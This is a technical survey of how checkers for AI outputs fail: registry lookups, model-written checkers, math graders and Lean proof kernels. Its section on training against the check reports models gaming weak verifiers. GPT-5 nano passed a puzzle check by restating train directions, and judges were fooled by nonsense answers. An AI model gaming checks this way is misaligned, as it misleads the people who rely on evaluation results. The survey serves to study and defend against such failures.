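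The list also changes over time. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 packages and 50 of them don't exist, a rate of 5%. Over the next year, people register 15 of the 50 names. An evaluator who looks up the same 1,000 names again gets a rate of 3.5%. If some of the new packages are malicious, the advice has become more dangerous even though its measured hallucination rate has fallen. If owners then delete 10 of the real packages, the rate rises to 4.5%.

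Keeping the old list avoids this problem for the old outputs, but it can make the lookup reject valid names from new models. Spracklen and colleagues, for example, used lists from January 2024. If a model trained in 2026 correctly recommended a package released in 2025, a lookup in those lists would reject it.

Krishna and colleagues count a package name as invented if it is missing from the registry or first appeared there after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. Later registrations therefore don't change the hallucination rate. If the cutoff is unknown, they use a date 90 days before the model's release. The rule doesn't suit a model that can search the web, because such a model may correctly name a package newer than its training data.

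Registry size may also affect the rate. In January 2025 the main JavaScript registry had about 3.4 million packages and the Rust registry about 170,000, so an invented JavaScript name is more likely to match a real package by chance. On average, 14.7% of JavaScript prompts and 24.7% of Rust prompts led to at least one invented name. Krishna and colleagues suggest that registry size explains part of the difference. If so, the measured rate for any language will tend to fall as its registry grows, even if models don't improve.

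### Checkers written by models

A checker has to accept every valid output, including ones its author never thought of. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write such checkers. The researchers asked 19 models to write programs that check whether a task was done correctly, for 222 tasks such as fixing a bug or handling a bank customer's request with a set of tools. They then ran these checkers on 4,993 hidden cases, of which 1,566 were valid solutions and 3,427 were invalid. The invalid ones included deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

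The checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones, depending on which model wrote the checker. GPT-6-astra did best overall, with a false acceptance rate of 5.4% and a false rejection rate of 32.6%, which gives a Youden's J of 0.62. If 5% of a model's outputs were invalid, a checker with these error rates would reject about 36% of all outputs, and 87% of those rejections would be mistakes. The error rates may be lower on ordinary outputs, since Yin and colleagues designed many of the cases to be difficult.

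Most of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected everything, which accounted for 88% to 96% of them in the nine models with detailed records. For one banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless query that the task allows. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that query. The model had tried to test the checker on a solution of its own but had no test runs left, and it submitted the checker anyway.

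An evaluator can catch a checker like this by running it on one known valid solution. Catching subtler faults takes several different valid solutions. In one software task, the model's checker passed the model's own tests, but the solutions in those tests all edited the same file. The checker then rejected valid solutions that edited a different file.

Published benchmarks have faulty checkers too. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because of faults in the original materials. In 35 of the 45, the checker counted skipped tests as passes.

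### Training against the check

Under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model may learn to meet only the part of a requirement that the check covers.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied this with puzzles about trains. The model reads a description of several trains, including whether each goes east or west, and has to write a rule that explains the directions. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, one suitable rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A simple checker tests only whether the model's answer gives the correct direction for each train in the puzzle, so it also accepts "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which just repeats the information in the puzzle.

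The researchers also used a stricter check that gives every train and car a new name and leaves everything else unchanged. The rule about red cars still works, but an answer about "train 0" fails because no train has that name any more. These are the results for four models on the 250 hardest puzzles, with the first column calculated from the published figures:

| Model | Passes the simple check | Passes after renaming |
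|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 68% | 44% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% |

GPT-5 nano does best of the four on the simple check, but on 184 of the 250 puzzles its answer passed only because it referred to particular trains or cars by name. These answers are invalid because the task was to find a rule. They may still contain no false statement about the trains, in which case an evaluator who checks only stated claims would find no hallucination in them.

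The GPT-4 and Ministral models, which Helff and colleagues believe had no training with verifiable rewards, never used this shortcut. That alone doesn't show that the training causes it, because the models differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with rewards from the simple check and the other with rewards from the renamed version. For the copy trained with the simple check, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the simple check kept rising while the other levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. For the copy trained with the renamed version, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the simple check caused the shortcut, at least in this model.

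Renaming does not catch every answer that explains nothing. A model could describe the cars of each eastbound train and say that any train matching one of the descriptions goes east, and that answer would still pass after renaming.

Training on weak tests does not always lead to shortcuts. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Some training runs used the benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and others used a separate set of about a hundred per task. In the main experiment, the runs with the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. Zhang then scored all the models on held-out tasks with the larger kind of test suite. The models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, and the upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points.

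The extra reward therefore came mostly from a difference in measurement. The original tests accepted some wrong programs from the start of training, and the share did not grow. The models had made the same mistakes before training. When a right and a wrong program for the same task both pass, they earn the same reward, so training does not favour the wrong one.

The result probably differs from the one on the train puzzles because copying the directions is a single trick that works on every puzzle, whereas the mistakes in the Python programs varied from task to task. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the studies they surveyed that the harm depended more on whether a model could find and repeat an error than on how common the error was at first. Zhang's result may also not extend to larger models or longer training, because the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400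 steps, or 800 in a follow-up.

### Falling rejection rates and held-out checks

After a model is trained against a check, the check can reject fewer of its outputs even though the outputs have become worse. Suppose a checker never rejects a valid output. Before training, 30% of the model's outputs are invalid and the checker accepts 10% of the invalid ones, so it rejects 27% of all outputs. After training, 40% are invalid, but most of these use a shortcut and the checker accepts 70% of the invalid outputs, so it rejects 12% of all outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes this combination of rising average reward and declining performance on the intended task as the signature of reward hacking.

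A held-out check, one that nobody has used to train the model or choose among its outputs, can reveal the problem. The evaluator runs both checks on outputs from before and after training. If both reject fewer outputs after training, the model has probably improved, but if only the check used in training rejects fewer, the model has probably adapted to that check. In the example, a held-out check that caught every invalid output would show the rate of invalid outputs rising from 30% to 40%.

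Held-out tasks show whether a model has memorised old answers, but detecting whether it has learned to exploit the checker requires a different check. A model that has learned to copy the directions of the trains will do the same on new puzzles, and the simple checker will accept those answers too.

The same distinction matters for coding agents, which often write and run tests while they work. If an agent keeps revising a program until it passes a test, passing that test is weak evidence of the program's quality. Wu and colleagues recommend hiding the final tests and their results until the agent has chosen its patch. They also warn that a new test may not be independent if the model that wrote the program also wrote the test, because it may misread the task the same way both times.

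Held-out checks can also be wrong. Rajan found that when a language model wrote tests to close gaps in test suites, 61.9% of them rejected the correct fix. Running each new test on the correct fix first would remove those tests, but the remaining ones may still reject other valid solutions. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 correct patches were written differently from the developers' version. Someone therefore needs to read a sample of the outputs that pass one check and fail the other. Zhang went through all 2,821 such programs from the main experiment and confirmed only 48% as wrong. For many of the others, the extra tests were faulty, and some of them rejected correct code or used inputs that the task did not allow.

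Developers can also look for weak tests before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward such programs (rank correlation 0.80). During training, 46% of the rewarded programs on the flagged tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks. A developer with limited time could therefore repair the flagged test suites first.

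A held-out check stays useful only while nobody optimises against it. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest rejections on the held-out check, that choice favours versions whose errors the check misses. The developer then needs to test the released model with a new check, or have a person read a random sample of the outputs the old check accepted.

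## Whether the checker reads the answer correctly

Many evaluations, especially in mathematics, compare a model's answer with an answer key. The grader first has to find the answer in the model's text and recognise it in whatever form it takes. If the grader fails, it marks a correct answer as wrong, which raises the measured hallucination rate.

### From the model's text to a verdict

Suppose a model must find what fraction of the 81 possible exam schedules is valid, and the correct answer is 4/27. A typical grader works in three steps, and an error at any of them can make it mark a correct answer wrong.

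The checker first searches the text for the final answer. If the model writes "12 of the 81 schedules are valid, so the share is 4/27, or about 15%", a rule that takes the last number finds 15 instead of 4/27. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) describes a similar problem in ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The grader looks for the exact words "The answer is B." and misses "The answer is (B)." When it finds no match, it picks an option at random, so it can also mark a wrong answer right. It failed to read 507 answers from a Llama model, of which 460 had the letter in brackets. Accepting both formats raised the model's score from 44.8% to 74.3% on the same stored outputs. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes another rule, which takes the first answer letter in a model's explanation and produced a gap of 48 percentage points between one model's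 score and those of comparable models.

The grader then normalises the answer, which means converting it to a standard form. In LaTeX, the usual markup for formulas, `\frac{4}{27}` and `\dfrac{4}{27}` both stand for 4/27 and differ only in printed size. If the grader doesn't convert one into the other, or doesn't remove a full stop from the end, it compares two different strings.

The checker's last step is to compare the answer with the key. If the key is 4/27, a string comparison rejects 12/81, although the two are equal. A numerical comparison accepts 12/81, but it rejects 0.148 if the answer has to be within 0.01% of the key, because rounding has changed the value by 0.1%. An algebra program such as SymPy can also compare formulas, but it can fail to recognize that two formulas are equal. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a SymPy-based comparison rejected −4in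 when the key was −4ni.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two more examples. In one, the key was C<sub>n</sub><sup>4</sup>, the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the grader rejected n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which is the same number written out. In the other, it rejected 45° because the key was π/4 radians. Recognising that these angles are equal takes a rule for converting units, and somebody has to write one for every unit that might come up.

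### Rewriting the key

Measuring how often a grader rejects correct answers usually requires someone to decide which answers are correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by rewriting the answer key in ways that can't change its meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so any rejection of these rewrites is an error. The study uses 2,990 keys from existing mathematics datasets and another 2,000 generated because sets and intervals are rare in those datasets. It applies 43 kinds of rewrite, including some that make the answer wrong, and collects 307,420 verdicts from four graders.

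Two of the graders are configurations of Math-Verify, one that looks for LaTeX (the default) and one that looks for plain expressions. The third is a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project. The fourth compares answers as strings, then as numbers, then algebraically. For each grader, Xin excluded rewrites in forms it isn't designed to handle, so the first column of results below covers between 22,953 and 31,266 rewrites, depending on the grader. The second column, calculated from her figures, covers the same 31,266 rewrites for all four.

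| Grader | Accepted, in forms it claims to handle | Accepted, all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87% |
| Strings, numbers, algebra | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

All of these rewrites are correct, so a perfect grader would accept 100%. The string normaliser leads in the first column only because sets and unreduced fractions such as 12/81, all of which it rejects, are outside its stated scope. Without the generated keys, acceptance still ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, so those keys did not cause the large differences between graders.

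The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Based on the overall acceptance rates, about 44% of the rewrites were accepted only by the LaTeX configuration, which is the default, and about 6% only by the plain one. The default is therefore more lenient overall, but it rejects some correct answers that the plain one accepts. Two research groups could both report using Math-Verify and get very different scores for the same outputs.

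Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's false rejections and 74.1% of the plain configuration's. These shares depend partly on the test, since half of all the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation, so rejection rates are a fairer comparison. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and about 3% of the others, so its main problem is stray characters. The plain configuration rejected 50% and about 38%, so cleaning up the text would leave many of its errors in place. In an earlier guide, Hugging Face, the company that makes Math-Verify, attributed such failures to the difficulty of reading LaTeX. Xin's results suggest that much of the work needed to fix the default configuration is simpler.

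Some graders also need another program to extract the answer first. When Xin put "The answer is" in front of the key, the string normaliser accepted 48.9% of the results and the two Math-Verify configurations accepted 39.6% and 28.2%. She doesn't count these rejections as defects, but an evaluator who passes unprocessed text to such a grader will have many correct answers marked wrong.

Xin's figures can't serve as the false rejection rate *r* for a particular model, because models don't use all these forms equally often.

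### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

Xin also tested wrong answers made by adding 1 to the keys. Three of the graders rejected every one. The fourth, which compares numbers as its second step, rejected all those with keys below 10,000 and accepted all those with keys of 10,000 or more.

The cause is the grader's relative tolerance. It accepts any number within 0.01% of the key, so the margin grows with the key. For a key of 5,000 the margin is 0.5 and 5,001 fails, but for a key of 10,000 the margin is exactly 1 and 10,001 passes. For a key of 1,000,000, the grader accepts everything from 999,900 to 1,000,100.

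Across all the keys, the grader accepted 16.0% of the answers that were off by one. This rate mostly reflects the test set, in which 206 of the 1,287 keys were 10,000 or more. The fault would never appear on a benchmark about small numbers, but it would affect every question on one about populations or large products.

A relative tolerance suits measured or rounded quantities, such as the power losses in *PS-HalluBench*, where the solver and the model may round differently. It doesn't suit counts or exact products, and the same 2% tolerance would probably have accepted many of the wrong products that one small model gave in the tests by Bolton and colleagues. A grader can avoid this by requiring an exact match whenever the question has an exact whole-number answer.

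### Rejected answers and unread answers

The grader with the tolerance fault accepted 87.3% of the correct rewrites and rejected none. On the other 12.7%, it crashed or failed to read the expression, including all 2,062 unreduced fractions, which it could not read. The two Math-Verify configurations always returned a verdict, so their only errors on correct rewrites were rejections.

Xin reports these failures separately because they need different repairs. A grader that can't read fractions needs a better parser (the part that turns text into a formula), while one that reads them but rejects them needs better comparison rules. Combining the two failures can also hide a fault. If a crash counts as a rejection, a grader that crashes on every wrong answer appears to reject them all.

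In a hallucination rate, an answer the checker can't read should lower coverage rather than count as invalid, because its validity is unknown. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) records wrong answers, unreadable answers and failed requests separately, but counts all three as incorrect when it computes accuracy. That may be reasonable for someone choosing a model for a product that can't use unreadable answers. But 100% minus that accuracy isn't a hallucination rate, because a request that times out produces no false statement.

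### Error rates on real answers

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based graders on models' answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o to label which answers matched the key, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The main results are for answers from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

They report precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts (1 − *r*). Precision in mathematics was about 0.99 or higher. Average recall was 0.86 for the simplest grader, which mainly matches strings, and 0.92 and 0.93 for the other two, one of which was Math-Verify. On general-science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

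These false rejections would inflate a measured hallucination rate. If 5% of a model's answers are invalid and the grader rejects them all, the measured rate would be about 12% with Math-Verify's recall in mathematics and about 55% with its recall of 0.47 in general science.

High precision doesn't guarantee a low false acceptance rate *a*. On the hardest dataset, Math-Verify had a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.877. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, it accepts about 79 of the correct answers and about one of the ten wrong ones. That makes *a* about 10%. If only 50 are correct, *a* is about 1% at the same precision and recall.

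Math-Verify also rejected a larger share of the correct answers from stronger models. Its recall averaged 0.92 for two models that reason at length, well below its recall for weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to compare. This biases comparisons between strong and weak models against the strong ones.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked only at rejected answers. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each and collected 226,000 answers that were in the required box but had been rejected by a common rule-based grader. Two language models reviewed these answers, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) to be correct. The researchers read 200 of those themselves and disagreed with one. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language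 in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistakes, not *r*. The model wrote about a million answers. If nearly all the answers the grader accepted were correct, *r* was probably a little over 10%.

Graders also treat models differently, and Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, separate the points a model loses because the grader can't find its answer from those it loses in the comparison. They told 36 models to end with "Final answer:" and the answer, and graded mathematics with a search for that phrase followed by Math-Verify. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to labels from a larger language model:

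| Model | Answer not found | Comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | −0.8 | −4.6 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | −29.0 | −1.4 | −30.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | −9.7 | −10.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −2.6 | −7.7 | −10.3 |

Llama-3 70B did not follow the required format in more than 60% of its mathematics answers, and the grader ranked it 13 places too low on average. A better method of extracting answers from its output would recover most of the lost accuracy, but would help Gemma-3 27B very little.

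### Rules and model judges on the same problems

A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without a special rule, but it can still make more grading errors than a rule-based grader. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The model judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

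The judge accepts more invalid answers and rejects more valid ones than the rules do, but it can still give a more accurate overall rate. If 30% of a model's answers are invalid, the rules would measure 37% and the judge 31%, because the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If 5% are invalid, the rules would measure 15% and the judge 19%. An evaluator who tested the judge only on the model with 30% invalid answers would therefore overestimate the judge's accuracy.

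Other judges do much better than this one. In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, two models with 12 and 14 billion parameters agreed with the reference labels on about 94% of answers to problems from MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500. The rule-based grader agreed on 73.3%, partly because many of the models being graded didn't follow the required format. The reference labels also come from a language model, so a mistake it shares with the judges would count as agreement. However, 11 people who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 97.5% of them.

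Judges can also accept text that contains no answer. Huang and colleagues took 471 problems and replaced the answers with various kinds of nonsense. When the replacement was an empty symbol such as a single "{", Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted it 44.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 0.4%. Models rarely answer like this by themselves, but one that the researchers trained with rewards from a small judge learned to do so. Judges that gave only a verdict, without first writing out their reasoning, were much harder to fool.

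### Required formats

Telling a model how to write its answer can make the answer easier to find, but the instruction can itself cause failures. The prompt for CyberMetric, a set of questions on computer security, showed the format with a placeholder where the answer should go. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* found that four of ten models misread it. Two returned mostly empty outputs and one copied the placeholder. All four gave valid responses once the researchers removed it.

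In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), the untrained version of Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 because it didn't reliably end with a line beginning "ANSWER:". Spot checks showed that it had often reached the right answer. Training that only taught the model to write this line would have looked like a large gain in ability.

Frontier models make formatting mistakes as well. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tests models on problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad and compares answers with the key by position, so one missing line can cause every later answer to be marked wrong. Repairing superficial faults, such as item labels the model had included, never lowered a score, and it raised Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0.

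A model can also follow the format perfectly and still get an unreliable score. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* describes a model that followed it on every question of one benchmark, but whose score varied by 9.5 points depending on a scoring choice that the benchmark doesn't report.

Whether a formatting mistake makes an output invalid depends on who or what will read it. If another program has to read the answer, the format is part of the requirement, because the program can't use a correct number in the wrong place. If a person will read it, the format only makes grading easier. Either way, the mistake is not a hallucination under the reference-based definition, because the answer states nothing false. An evaluator should therefore count format failures separately and test the prompt by checking a few outputs from every model before running the whole benchmark.

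### A second grader for rejected answers

Since rule-based graders mostly err by rejecting correct answers, several groups have a language model review only the rejected answers. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) does this for research-level problems. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to do the review, and using it during training took about 6% more computation than using the rule-based grader alone.

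The review can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it lowers *r* and tends to raise *a*. If the MATH-500 judge reviewed everything the rules rejected, and the two made mistakes independently, *r* would fall from 10.4% to 1.7%, but *a* would rise from zero to 33.6%. For a model with 5% invalid answers, the measured rate would then be 4.9%, which is almost exactly right. For a model with 30% invalid answers, it would be 21%, which is further from the true rate than the 37% measured with the rules alone.

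Assuming independence is too generous, because the answers that the rules reject are often hard to compare. Huang and colleagues tested small judge models on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B accepted 59% of the correct ones, and about a fifth of the answers it accepted were wrong. A model trained for verification accepted 86% of the correct ones, and a tenth of the answers it accepted were wrong, but it accepted one kind of nonsense answer 28.5% of the time. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues did not report how often their reviewer accepts wrong answers. An evaluator needs that rate before using a reviewer to measure hallucination.

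A reviewer of rejections also never sees the wrong answers that the first grader accepted, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

### Publishing the grader's version and settings

Xin recommends that studies name the grader and report its version, its settings for finding answers and the version of the software it runs on. Gupta and Joshi would add its coverage and error rates. These details let readers see whether two published scores were measured the same way. If researchers also publish the raw outputs, anyone can regrade them with a better program, which is how *Same Outputs, Different Scores* could correct the ScienceQA result without running the model again.

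Evaluators can also run a small version of Xin's test before they grade anything. They give the grader each key as if it were a model's answer, first unchanged, then with a full stop, then inside the sentence that the prompt asks for, and then with 1 added. The first three should pass and the last should fail. The test needs no language model or human labels. It would have exposed the missing brackets in ScienceQA's rule if the evaluator had included that spelling, and the tolerance fault if any key was 10,000 or more.

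## Whether the checker's verdict is right

A bug in a checker's own code can make it return the wrong verdict, even when it has the right specification, covers the whole requirement and parses the answer correctly. Such a bug can make a proof assistant accept a false theorem, or make a solver report that a solvable problem has no solution.

### What has to be trusted

A proof assistant's kernel checks whatever the search for a proof produces, as *What is the kernel?* explains, so users should have to trust only the kernel. But Lean's official kernel depends on GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, and on Lean's runtime, which manages memory. Both have had faults. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce incorrect results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2.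 The same release fixed a memory fault in the runtime that could lead to a proof of a false statement, but only on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, so the same file could pass on one computer and fail on another.

Some proofs also depend on the compiler. Lean can run a long calculation as compiled code, which is faster than using the kernel, and then accept the result as an axiom. The security company Trail of Bits used this feature to write a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a few lines long, that Lean's editor marked as checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the compiled version of a text-handling function disagreed with its logical definition in an extreme case. This produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The kernel was not at fault. The editor's check mark gave no sign of the extra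 axiom, but Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms showed it.

When the output is a program with a proof of correctness, running it also depends on the language's runtime. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes an experiment in which a Claude agent ran about 106 million automated tests on a compression program whose core had been proved correct in Lean. The agent found no memory faults in the program's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. It also found a crash in the part of the program that reads archive files, which nobody had verified.

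The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks. The strictest uses a program called comparator. It builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox (an isolated part of the computer), compares the theorem with a trusted copy, looks for extra axioms and sends the proof to one or more kernels. This still assumes that the sandbox is secure and that at least one of the kernels is correct. Lean's *Comparator* adds that the sandbox depends on the operating system and the hardware. The manual recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs nobody has reviewed.

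### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, on 25 July 2026. It had no gaps marked to be filled later, and Lean accepted it.

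The disproof was false. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, describes what happened in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later and released it the same day in *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The kernel had dropped some parts of certain complicated definitions before checking them, so it could miss a badly formed expression there. De Moura calls this an error in the program, not in Lean's underlying logic. Only code that sent a definition straight to the kernel could trigger the error, because Lean checks those parts of ordinary code before they reach the kernel.

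The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not have the same fault, but the week-old version involved had an unrelated one, which its developers had since fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's fault. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix in Lean, suggests instead that both faults surfaced at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

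De Moura mainly concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, but that users need current versions of both. He also notes that a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its code for these definitions was ported from the official kernel. Using two checkers therefore gives much less protection than it seems to if one contains code copied from the other.

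Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, questions how much Lean's kernel does. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, he acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but he thinks the case has lessons. HOL Light, a proof assistant with a kernel of about 500 lines, builds recursive functions and complicated data types outside the kernel from simpler principles. A mistake in that outer code makes a proof fail rather than producing a false theorem. The Collatz fault was in the kind of feature that HOL Light keeps outside its kernel. Lean's design has benefits in return, such as faster calculation inside proofs and proofs that contain runnable programs. A smaller kernel also wouldn't protect against a faulty compiler.

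### Faults that independent checkers caught or missed

In March 2026, de Moura had argued that independent kernels had caught every earlier fault in Lean's. Seven faults in Rocq, another major proof assistant, came to light that same month, so Lean is not unusual in having them. Over the summer, Lean's developers fixed eight faults that could have let a false theorem through:

| Release | Faults fixed | Effect on other checks |
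|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | one | none on comparator |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | the Collatz fault | comparator affected, lean4lean affected, nanoda not |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | three more | one affected comparator, unless it also used an external kernel |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | two in the kernel, one in the runtime | nanoda caught one kernel fault and missed the other, and the runtime fault did not affect it |

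AI models helped find several of these faults. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding the first. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the three August faults in the last row using the company's internal models. The three additional faults in the third row come from a longer list of repairs in *Lean 4.33.0* (2026). The developers made most of those repairs as a precaution or for faults they don't consider a known danger.

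The August kernel fault, which nanoda missed, is a stronger exception to de Moura's argument than the Collatz case. Nanoda accepted the same false proof, apparently because it had the same fault, so nobody needed to find a second one. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says the developers believe lean4lean did not have this fault. But lean4lean did have the July fault, which nanoda lacked, so neither is simply the better choice for a second check.

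Lean now comes with five kernels, including two that their developers have verified. Verifying a kernel means proving that it accepts only valid proofs, and even partial verification can help. *Lean4Lean* (2024), the paper on the checker of that name, reports that the project had already uncovered one soundness bug. But a verified kernel that runs on Lean's runtime could still be exposed to a memory fault there.

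The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests proof checkers, ran 36 of them in late November 2026 on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine of the checkers accepted at least one invalid proof. Lean's official kernel judged all 247 correctly, but its score is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because several of the tests appear to reproduce faults that its developers had already repaired, and no test can be written to reproduce a fault that nobody has found yet.

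Requiring several kernels to agree lowers the false acceptance rate *a* but can raise the false rejection rate *r*. Lean4lean accepted none of the invalid proofs but rejected 7 of the 150 valid ones, according to its Lean Kernel Arena page. The test proofs are unusual, so *r* is probably lower for ordinary proofs. An evaluator who runs several kernels should still investigate a disagreement before counting the proof as invalid.

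### Solvers and certificates

A SAT solver determines whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. An SMT solver does the same for conditions that also involve data such as numbers or text. If the answer is yes, the solver returns values that meet the conditions, and anyone can test them. A wrong "no" is harder to detect because it comes with no values to test.

Solver bugs of this kind do occur. A fault in the widely used compiler gcc once made the SAT solver MiniSat report that a solvable problem had no solution, although MiniSat's own code was correct. *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*, by the software company TBTL, describes a fault in an SMT solver that the company found while testing its own verification tool. A misplaced check for numbers that were too large could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs. Verification tools typically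 use a solver to search for an input that makes a program misbehave, so if the solver wrongly reports that none exists, a faulty program passes.

Testers look for wrong answers from a solver by generating problems whose answers they already know. For instance, if an exam-scheduling problem has a valid schedule, adding an exam that clashes with nothing can't make the problem impossible. A solver that then answers "impossible" has a bug. Such tests can show that a solver makes mistakes, but not how often it makes them on ordinary problems, because the testers choose problems likely to expose mistakes.

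Certificates reduce the need to trust the solver. A valid exam schedule is its own certificate, but with two slots the solver has to prove that no schedule exists. The clashes among A, B and C give a SAT solver six conditions:

1. A or B is in slot 2.
2. A and B are not both in slot 2.
3. A or C is in slot 2.
4. A and C are not both in slot 2.
5. B or C is in slot 2.
6. B and C are not both in slot 2.

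The solver can then issue a certificate with two more lines:

7. A is not in slot 2 (from 2, 4 and 5).
8. Contradiction (from 7, 1, 3 and 6).

To check line 7, the checker assumes A is in slot 2. Conditions 2 and 4 then put B and C in slot 1, which breaks condition 5. For line 8, A is in slot 1, so conditions 1 and 3 put B and C in slot 2, which breaks condition 6. The checker does not search, because each line lists which conditions to use and in what order.

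Version 4.12 of Lean introduced a command called `bv_decide`, which turns a statement about bits into a SAT problem. An external solver shows that the problem has no solution and produces a certificate in a standard format called LRAT. Lean then checks the certificate. If a bug in the solver produces a wrong answer, the certificate should fail the check, and the user gets no verdict instead of a false one.

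A certificate covers only the conditions the solver received, so someone still has to trust the translation from exams to the six conditions. `bv_decide` also relies on Lean's compiler, because it runs part of its check as compiled code. The Lean manual describes such uses as generally trustworthy, but comparator can't check the resulting proofs because it has no access to the compiler.

An evaluator can also catch some solver errors without a certificate. If a model returns a schedule for a problem that the solver reported as impossible, the evaluator should still run the clash checker on it. If the schedule passes all the comparisons, the solver was wrong. If the model and the solver both report that the problem is impossible, only a certificate can rule out a shared mistake.

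### Timeouts and other missing verdicts

A checker may time out, crash or return "unknown". Suppose it receives 1,000 outputs, accepts 850, rejects 50 and times out on 100. Even if every verdict it returned is right, the true invalid rate could be anywhere from 5%, if all 100 unresolved outputs are valid, to 15%, if none are.

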